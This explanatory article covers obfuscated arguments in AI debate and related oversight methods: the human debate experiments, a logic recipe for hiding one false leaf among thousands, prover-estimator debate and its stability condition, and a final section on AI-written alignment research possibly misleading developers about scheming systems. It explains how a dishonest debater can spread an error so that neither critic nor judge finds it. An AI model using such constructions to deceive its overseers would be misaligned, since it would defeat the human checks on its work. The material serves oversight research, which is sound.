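# Obfuscated arguments outside debate: checking AI-written research, proofs and explanations

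## What an obfuscated argument is

An obfuscated argument is a large argument for a false conclusion in which almost every step holds. Neither its author nor an equally able critic can locate the few steps that fail, and the judge cannot tell it from an honest argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to a programmer putting all the logic for some task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to find them, and the programmer probably will too.

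The problem comes from scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* (2020), after more than a year of work at OpenAI on one such method, AI debate. In that work, people stood in for the AI systems. Researchers have since raised similar concerns about long machine-generated proofs, explanations of neural networks, and AI-written research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Whether these are the same problem depends on what went wrong in the debates.

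### One path through a tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for the people training them. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The hope is that a system rewarded for winning many such games against a copy of itself will learn to give answers that survive attack. After training, it can answer without a debate.

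Their running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater chose the most damaging reply available at each step. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and looking at the final score.

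For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds, and the judge only has to do addition and one primality test.

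Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate lets a judge who can do only quick computations settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The hope that debate would also work in practice rested on a claim about people and machines, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They thought experiments would have to establish this in each setting.

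The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and in the prime-counting game Bob needs it to know which half-count is wrong. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate work in the second half of 2019, shows what happens when he doesn't know. Suppose both debaters can count exactly in short intervals, but for longer ones have only a rule of thumb whose errors average out to zero. They happen to know that the true count for one long interval is y. The dishonest debater claims y + k, estimates each half with the rule of thumb, and spreads the discrepancy evenly over the two, so that both figures are a little high and neither looks wrong. Her opponent has to choose a half without knowing where the error is. The excess halves with each split. If there are many more splits than log₂ k (about ten when k is a thousand), then by the time the debate reaches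 an interval short enough to count, her figure is probably correct and the count won't expose her false claim.

### The human experiments

When this work began, no language model could sustain the kind of debate the proposal needed, so people played every part. The debaters understood physics and the judges did not, which stood in for the gap between a very capable AI system and its supervisor. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose such a high target because they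 wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown one.

Free-form debates fell well short. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case, and debates went wrong even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team responded with rules. In each round both sides stated a few supporting claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim only, so that the debate narrowed to something small enough to judge. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity: "the iceberg" meant the ice alone when that helped and the ice plus its air bubble when that helped. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater puts a question to a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the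 opponent could know which meaning would turn out to be convenient. (With human debaters the team had to approximate the copy.)

By August 2020, the debate rules looked good enough to try to break. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people with good physics knowledge and a talent for "argumentation and deception" to argue the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, and the project offered $30 an hour to people willing to train for the honest role. Judges were recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and had five minutes for the final round. Workers recruited through another service, Positly, often read carelessly or reasoned poorly, so the team wrote a screening test. To pass, people had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that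 the judges didn't know the subject well.

The rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but not with a problem Barnes had already met while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet went farther. When arguing the honest side, she could not find the mistake.

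A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nothing near the top of each tree indicates which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node. The honest trees did not look very different. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. A judge would directly check only the claims at the bottom of the tree, called leaves. The debaters' sharpest disagreement over the leaves of this honest tree was roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim before siding with the honest debater.

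They concluded that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix, and concluded that the problem might be an important limit on debate. They did not claim to have discovered the possibility, which Irving and others had raised in theory years before. The new finding was that it occurred in ordinary-language arguments about icebergs.

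In an April 2021 interview with Filan for the podcast *AXRP*, Barnes said the team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the trick works in general, so there is no win rate to cite. The team also had not systematically given the trees to other physicists to see whether they could spot the flaws. In a 2025 comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes added that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, which would not all fail together. Irving replied that later experiments on supervising AI were too underpowered to detect the problem at all. The 2020 work therefore gives good reason to think that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but almost no information about how common they are.

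### The conditions

In the sense that Barnes and Christiano gave the term, an argument is obfuscated when all of the following hold.

1. The conclusion is false.
2. Only a few steps are flawed, and those few are enough to bring the argument down.
3. The argument is too large for random checking of its steps to have much chance of finding a flaw.
4. Neither the author nor an equally able critic can locate the flaw.
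5. The judge cannot tell the argument from an honest one, and nobody can show the judge that a critic would have found a flaw had there been one.

Condition 4 separates obfuscation from ordinary trickery. In ordinary trickery, the deceiver knows where the flaw is, so a critic who knows everything the deceiver knows can point to it. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters are sure the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

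The last condition needs more explanation. Suppose an honest debater makes a long, correct argument, and her opponent says it contains a mistake that he cannot find. If she could show that someone of his ability would have found it, his failure would count in her favour, and the judge could tell her argument from an obfuscated one. But she may be unable to show this, because it is untrue, because she doesn't know whether it is true, or because she knows it only from long experience that she cannot pass on to a layperson. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge then sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely and another who thinks it is likely. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell them apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and a step checked in the dishonest one almost always is too.

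Later definitions tend to leave out the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one whose flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters to find, and adds that such an argument lets the dishonest side force a draw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim broken into subclaims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which, so the honest side can only guess. Both definitions amount to condition 4. The difference matters because some arguments meet these shorter definitions but not the longer one.

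### An example that is too easy

RSA-2048 is one of these cases. It is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and backs it with a proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and no prime factor greater than X.

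She knows that at least one of his claims is false. She cannot say which, because he chose X to make them look about equally likely to be false, and if she could reliably pick the false one, she could factor RSA-2048. He replies that her proof contains a mistake but that he does not know where. Expanding the steps of both arguments does not settle the dispute. Each time they reach a small claim, one side calls it correct and the other calls it very probably correct.

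Barnes and Christiano thought that this example would not be a problem in a real debate, because the two arguments differ in a way that a layperson can understand. Finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Once the honest debater has explained this, her opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof has none, even though her own failure to find a factor isn't evidence either way. The judge could also refuse all arguments that rest on a computation known to be hard. The example meets the first four conditions but not the fifth.

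The physics arguments were worrying because there was no such contrast. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find a tree suspicious if it used forces where an energy argument would be simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is nearly always in that position.

### How one false leaf hides among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that shows how a flaw can become as rare as the author likes. A debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that, for all either side knows, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

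- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, that is, if A then F

Exactly one of A and A ⇒ F is false. Together they imply F, which is false, so they cannot both be true. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, because logicians count an implication with a false premise as true.

If her critic challenges (1), she picks another coin-flip proposition, B, and splits again:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Together these imply A. If A is true, both hold, whatever B is. If A is false, only (1.1) fails when B is true, and only (1.2) fails when B is false. She defends (2) the same way, with a third proposition C in place of B and A ⇒ F in place of A. Every true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and every false claim into one true and one false, so the tree contains one false leaf however far she goes. This is why (1.2) has such a clumsy form. If she had split A into B and B ⇒ A, a true A could have had a false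 B beneath it, and false leaves would have accumulated.

Ten levels of splitting give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 100 of them at random finds the false one with probability 100/1,024, or about 10%. A debate does worse because it follows a single path. The honest debater has to guess at each of ten forks, so she reaches the false leaf one time in 1,024. With another ten levels, the tree has more than a million leaves, and 100 random checks find the false one about once in ten thousand attempts. If instead one leaf in twenty were false, 100 random checks would miss every flaw less than 1% of the time. The conditions therefore require that an argument have few flaws as well as be large.

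The method for ordinary-language debates follows the same principle. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantive enough that, if false, it helps prove the false answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has made so many false assumptions that her conclusion follows easily.

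The weak point of this construction is finding enough propositions that are coin flips to both debaters. A critic who could find out whether A is true would know which half of the tree to attack, and ten such facts would lead her to the false leaf. So both debaters must be unable to settle any proposition on that path, yet the judge must be able to settle the leaf at its end, which is built from those same propositions. Nothing in the logic example guarantees that both conditions can hold at once. RSA-2048 meets both, because nobody knows where the factors lie but anyone can test a candidate by division. It is unclear whether an author can arrange the same for an arbitrary claim, and in her 2025 comment Barnes called it plausible that her general recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how coherent the debaters' knowledge is.

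### What remains for a debater with limited computing power

The original hope was that two debaters could vouch for an argument far too large for anyone to write down. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, we can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, provides a complete written proof, and Arthur checks it with an ordinary computer and coin tosses. Such debaters can therefore support only what somebody could have written out and checked in full.

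But then the debate adds little. With enough computing power to check every step, both sides could write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a careful human could check them. A reader of the 2020 report suggested a similar scheme, in which each debater writes out the whole case in advance and the opponent quotes from it to expose a contradiction or a gap. Barnes agreed that this works, as long as the argument is short enough to write down.

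An argument can therefore be obfuscated only if it is too large to check in full. If the checker can check every step, condition 3 fails and the problem disappears. This is why proof checkers, programs that verify every line of a formal proof, matter so much to the mathematical case. A large argument can also be safe if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong, because a handful of random checks will then find a wrong step.

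Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small enough or robust enough, because of how expertise works. An expert may be entitled to 90% confidence in an answer and still be unable to write down, in any reasonable time, an argument for 90% confidence in which a layperson can follow every step. The expert's own reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the layperson lacks and that the expert trusts because they have worked before. Spelling it out for an outsider can take a great deal of text. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, suggests that if a language model has learned quick and effective rules of thumb in training, a version of its reasoning that people could check step by step might be about as long as its training data.

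In the theory of proof, a checking method is sound if false conclusions do not pass it, and complete if an honest arguer can get true conclusions past it. If a judge accepts long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, a false conclusion will eventually pass. If the judge rejects all such arguments, the method is sound but much less useful, since many true conclusions have no other kind of argument to support them. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can easily get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has since reduced this trade-off with a new protocol, for arguments that are robust in a sense the paper defines.

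### Iterated amplification

None of this requires two debaters. In iterated amplification, a method Christiano devised, a person who cannot answer a question directly breaks it into subquestions, passes them to a model trained to imitate people on small tasks, and combines the answers. Researchers then train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. They repeat the process, training each new model to reproduce the answers from a deeper tree of questions. For the holiday, one branch would look up fares, another climates and a third passport rules. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that amplification and debate are closely related, since both rely on a tree too large for anyone to inspect. Two debaters follow one path through the tree, while amplification trains a model to give the answer that the whole tree would produce.

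A reader of the 2020 report asked how the problem would show up there. Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. Barnes added that one cannot always tell, without unpacking the entire tree, whether it uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer or uses a good one and gets the right answer.

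This version has no opponent, and nobody has to intend to deceive. The flaw can enter when whoever splits the question chooses subquestions that look sensible but that the model can only guess at. Most of the five conditions still clearly apply, including a wrong answer, a large tree and no obvious sign of the error. The fourth is less clear, because an honest model might be able to report which questions it was guessing at, and Barnes does not address this in her two sentences. She said a longer post was coming, but a reader who later looked for it could not find one.

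## How the problem was made precise for debate

The five conditions refer to an equally able critic and an argument too large to check, but they don't quantify the critic's ability or the argument's size, as a theorem must. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, quantified both for arguments that someone can write out in full. Later work has tried to extend this to arguments that nobody can write out in full.

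### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a task as a list of step-by-step instructions, some of which call for human judgement. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Running the statistics is mechanical, but excluding studies with clear methodological flaws takes judgement. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. A review that takes T steps may need up to T human judgements, which is far too many to collect for a single training example.

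In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the review and predicts what a person would say wherever the instructions call for judgement. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, consults a person at most once, and decides for Alice if the step is correct and for Bob if it isn't.

Each party has a budget. The honest debater may compute for a limited time, the judge for much less, and the judge may consult human judgement only a limited number of times. A dishonest debater has no limit at all. The protocol succeeds if two things hold:

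- When the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- When the true answer is no, Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any task of T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however many steps the task has.

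People disagree with each other, so the paper also treats human judgement as random. Alice might say that three quarters of raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters and checks whether close to three quarters find a flaw. Errors of size 1/T at each of T steps can add up to a wrong conclusion, so this version needs an extra condition: if no answer's probability shifts by more than δ, the final answer's probability shifts by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. Every T-step task satisfies this with K around T. But the number of human judgements grows with K², so the theorem saves work only when K is well below √T, which is 100 for a task of 10,000 steps.

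An obfuscated argument can't succeed in such a debate. Alice has to lay out everything in steps that a person could judge. Bob can, by assumption, predict the judgement at every step, and his budget is large enough to go through them all, so he finds the flaw by reading. This requires that somebody be able to write the whole argument down, a limitation that Barnes and Christiano had already identified. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left longer arguments as an open problem and cited obfuscation as the obstacle.

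### Why splitting brings the problem back

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accounts for the longer arguments by adding a second oracle to the model, which represents the rules of thumb that the debaters have learned. This oracle can answer everything the human oracle can and more, and it returns "I don't know" when it has no answer. A program can expand any one of the oracle's answers into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

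Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps when she uses her rules of thumb, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full argument then has a million steps. An apparent shortcut is for Alice to write only the 1,000 rule-of-thumb steps, expand the one Bob picks, and let him pick again from the expansion. Alice then writes 2,000 steps, and the judge still checks only one.

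This works only if Bob can pick the right step. Alice can build her argument from questions to which the second oracle returns "I don't know." She answers each one yes or no anyway, and exactly one answer is wrong. Bob learns nothing from consulting the same oracle, so he has to expand all 1,000 steps and loses the saving. The claims about where the factors of RSA-2048 lie are an argument of this kind. The failure can occur in a tree with only two levels.

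The post explores a repair in which Bob tests Alice on a problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring case, he could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice, one that has not seen the debate, which intervals contain a factor of the product. He can then expose her if she pretends to know. For this to work in general, Bob must be able to make solved problems that look just like the real ones, and sometimes he can't. For example, finding an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function takes an enormous search. If the output can vary between puzzles, Bob can make a solved puzzle by choosing an input and computing its output, but if every puzzle asks for the same output, making a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one.

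A reader asked why Alice wouldn't just say she doesn't know. According to the reply, not knowing would count against her only if the planted problem could be shown to be about as hard as the one in the debate. The researchers did not know how to formalise that, but they had a different protocol with better properties.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Bob only has to say how probable each subclaim is, instead of finding the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

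Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims. For a proof cut into parts, the rule is that the claim holds if every part does.
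3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a yes or no for the claim. Alice's payment depends on how far this result lies from the probability Bob gave the claim earlier, and on whether she named the right direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over.

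When the debate reaches a leaf, a person judges it, and the last payment depends on the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability.

For example, suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for its parts imply 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains 0.3 units on average, and if she said it was too low, she loses 0.3. Whatever she gains, Bob loses. The unit is 1 at the leaf and shrinks by a factor of ρ with each step back to an earlier round. Alice can also receive a small opening reward, and she is more likely to get it if Bob gave her answer a higher probability.

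Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which puts every subclaim at 90%. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in that round. If the subclaims are leaves, she picks one and says that 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. It would also be zero if she said "too high," so Bob defeats the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

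In the general proof, Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, averaged over many questions, can't distinguish between the true answers and answers drawn from his probabilities. The proof constructs such probabilities by repeated correction. Bob starts by giving every combination the same probability. If someone with Alice's abilities could run a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them to defeat that test, then repeats the process for any other such test. This kind of correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard bound on it limits how many adjustments he can need.

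A winning Bob therefore needs only a computation of limited size, each step of which may use Alice's abilities. The size grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice each split would have to be small. As the paper points out, nobody can run the correction procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but training would still have to find him.

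### Stability

Alice must also be able to win when she is right, which requires an assumption about her argument. Suppose a claim is split into q subclaims, and their answers follow any joint distribution in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such distribution, the rule gives the wrong answer for the claim with probability at most ρε. The protocol assumes this holds at every claim the debate might visit. The doubt about a claim is then at most ρ times the largest doubt about any of its subclaims.

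The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies are favourable. Overturning 50 of those leaves 150, which is no longer a majority. If Bob says that 50 of the 200 are wrong but can't say which, he doubts each favourable study by 25% and the claim by 100%. He can't overturn the majority with less doubt about the studies, so ρ is 4.

Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie by spreading the error across subclaims. If he is wrong about a claim by some amount and keeps his later figures consistent with it, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim by at least that amount divided by ρ. The next round's unit is ρ times as large, so Alice's reward for pointing to that subclaim is as large as it would have been for pointing to the original lie.

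An unstable argument lets Bob do this. Suppose a claim holds only if all ten of its subclaims hold, and all ten do. Bob lies and gives the claim a 0% probability of being true. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is off by 100 percentage points on the claim but by only 10 on each subclaim, so ρ is 10. If Alice splits each subclaim into ten in the same way, and then does so again, there are a thousand leaves, and he is off by 0.1 percentage points on each.

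Suppose the payments were set for ρ = 2. With three splits, the opening payment is 1/2⁴, or 0.0625, and an honest Alice would collect it from an honest Bob. This Bob pays her nothing at the start, nothing on average from the consistency checks, and 0.001 at the leaf. An Alice who defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument averages zero. Bob's figures are the same in both cases, and the judge would need a great many debates to distinguish an average of 0.001 from zero.

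The payments could instead be set for ρ = 10. Every split into q subclaims is q-stable, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the opening payment would then fall to 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of splits, before it gets a useful signal. In the example, that is 1,000 debates instead of 8. So an unstable argument can still be judged, but training would take about as many debates as if Bob had to pick subclaims blindly in the older protocol.

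The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's average payment. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her splits are ρ-stable, she can secure an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful. For every Alice, there is also a Bob, of the limited size described above, who holds her average payment to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, so an Alice who is right 70% of the time gets at most about 70% of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against him.

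Only the first half uses stability, which is why the paper describes it as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If stability fails, Alice may lose with a true argument, but she still can't profit from a false one. That is correct, but on questions where every argument Alice can make is unstable, an honest answer may also earn almost nothing, so training gives her little reason to be honest about them.

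Some condition of this kind may be hard to avoid. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. A single prover carries out the task, and the judge spot-checks the human judgements it relies on. They assume that the output would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements changed. If errors in 1% of the judgements would not change the output, one version of their method needs on the order of a hundred checks, regardless of the total number of judgements.

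Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle. When the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge would have to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this because Bob points to the wrong one. Both methods still require someone to carry out the whole task in steps that people could judge, so neither covers the arguments that make recursion attractive.

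### Barnes's objection

The mathematics impressed Barnes. But in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Her main reason was that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She read stability as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

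She was commenting on the 2025 definition, which she took to require that a claim's error be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition lets the error grow by a factor of ρ. Her objection still applies, but its strength now depends on the size of ρ, which is 10 for a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims.

Jacob Pfau, who has written on debate with Irving, suggested two possible reasons for Barnes's view. She might have known all along that obfuscation threatened only completeness, in which case the result might not be new to her but could still be a significant update for most people who knew of the problem. Or she might think that proving a small winning Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed the first guess, but her main point was still that the 2020 examples were unsolved.

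Irving agreed with her assessment, and in a separate reply added that stability is only one of three requirements. The argument must also be compact, and Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without the last requirement, stability would be easy to achieve, because one could rewrite a question in an algebraic form that has endless redundant evidence for the answer that Alice could not evaluate.

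Barnes seems to be right about the 2020 debates, since the near-certainty that judges needed there suggests that the arguments had little tolerance for error. For such arguments, the protocol gives the judge roughly what a policy of ignoring suspicious arguments already gave. The protocol improves on that policy when arguments are stable. Under the old policy, an honest debater could lose even with a stable argument. The new protocol rewards her for it, and the judge doesn't have to recognise which sort of argument it is.

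How useful this is depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments. For the 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at the bottom of the argument. The construction takes majority votes among the pieces of evidence, a method that goes back to von Neumann. They noted that someone must still judge whether the evidence is independent, and they did not know how well people can do that.

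Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments are available. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge can't see, and argue over whether it uses a particular second theorem. Showing the judge a valid proof doesn't settle this, since the first theorem may have several. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such an argument.

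### Whether obfuscation needs special conditions

Stability restricts the honest side's arguments, but the dishonest side's options may already be restricted. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a reader suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in particular circumstances, which we may be able to identify. To make such an argument, the dishonest side has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with factoring, but it may be hard for other questions, and we may be able to tell which ones. If so, a judge could trust long arguments except where there were signs that obfuscation was possible.

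The reply contrasted factoring with a milder and more common situation, in which Alice is asked for the best design for something and can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can beat her if he has more time, so the judge can give each side extra time in turn and see whether the outcome changes. Extra time doesn't help in this way with factoring, because there is nothing between making no progress and finding a factor. One would have to show that such wide gaps occur only alongside some further structure that a protocol can exploit, and nobody has shown this.

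The reader who made the suggestion also saw a possible problem with it. Much of what a model knows rests on an argument of the form "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data." The reader's example was a model that learns to translate by training on text in one language, without seeing any translations. Such a model might know what a sentence means, but its evidence would be scattered over a huge number of other sentences, each of which contributes almost nothing. A debater who cited that evidence for a wrong translation could spread the error just as thinly, and nothing unusual about the question would warn the judge. Barnes used this kind of translation too, as a counterexample to the hope that there is usually a compact, stable argument for whatever the debaters know.

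The reader also had a doubt about the counterexample, because a false account of a language has to fit an enormous amount of text, and it may be hard to invent one that doesn't soon contradict itself. Neither the suggestion nor the counterexample came with a proof or an experiment. But learned knowledge of this sort is common, whereas factoring is an unusual case, so the translation example is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognize obfuscation from the circumstances in which it arises.

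### What the theorems specify

To turn a worry about long arguments into a statement that can be proved or refuted, researchers specified a class of adversaries, a budget for each party, and a definition of success, and connected them with a theorem.

| | Dishonest side | Honest side | Human judgement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | No limit on computation | About T log T steps | A constant number of queries | Someone can write out all T steps |
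| Prover-estimator debate | Alice from a fixed class; Bob unlimited | Alice from the same class; Bob somewhat larger | One leaf per debate | Alice knows the answers and ρ is small (for completeness only) |
| Single-prover proofs (Chen and colleagues) | Unlimited or polynomial time, depending on the version | Polynomial time | On the order of 1/ε queries in one version | The output survives a fraction ε of wrong judgements |

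The class of adversaries determines which attacks the result covers. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can be any member of a fixed set of functions, and Bob can call on the same functions. The set might stand for all language models of a given design and size. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theorem assumes Bob knows what Alice knows. This is plausible if they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

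The budgets determine whether obfuscation can come up at all. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of about a million logic gates can settle a question, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate Bob is pointing to and three to check it. But the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong. The result therefore doesn't apply to arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

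The two debate protocols offer different guarantees. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side wins more often than not on every question, and repeating the debate can make the verdict as reliable as needed. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee is about average rewards over many questions. A well-trained Alice will answer almost all of them correctly if her arguments meet the conditions and Bob trains until he is close to the best possible opponent for her. This guarantee does not let a judge determine the right answer from a single debate.

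The main theorem of prover-estimator debate turned out to be wrong in its 2025 version. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning his probability for each subclaim taken alone. In the example with ten necessary subclaims, Bob's marginal probability for each is 90%, which is only slightly off. But given that the first nine hold, his probability for the tenth is zero, which is as wrong as it could be. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 paper lists them as authors.

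## The view that the problem carries over to AI-written alignment research

Both debate protocols end with a person judging one small claim, and their theorems assume the verdict is correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research depends on many claims that people judge badly. If so, AI agents writing this research could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and three of its four authors, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, have worked on debate. It makes the strongest case that something like obfuscation threatens AI-written research.

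### The plan

The plan they criticise begins with AI agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. The developer checks that these agents are not scheming, which here means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. The agents then help gather evidence about the next, more capable generation. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys that generation, which helps study the one after it. People hand over more of the work each time, until the agents outperform them at every relevant task. The hope is that if each gain is small, each generation can do the research needed to align the next.

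Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming, given all the research so far. It might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement, and at present it could even rest on a survey of research staff. The developer needs the assessment to show a low risk and to be calibrated, so that about 1% of systems given a 1% risk scheme. If the next generation will do alignment research too, the assessment must also estimate the probability that people can evaluate that research, so a mistake in one round can affect the next.

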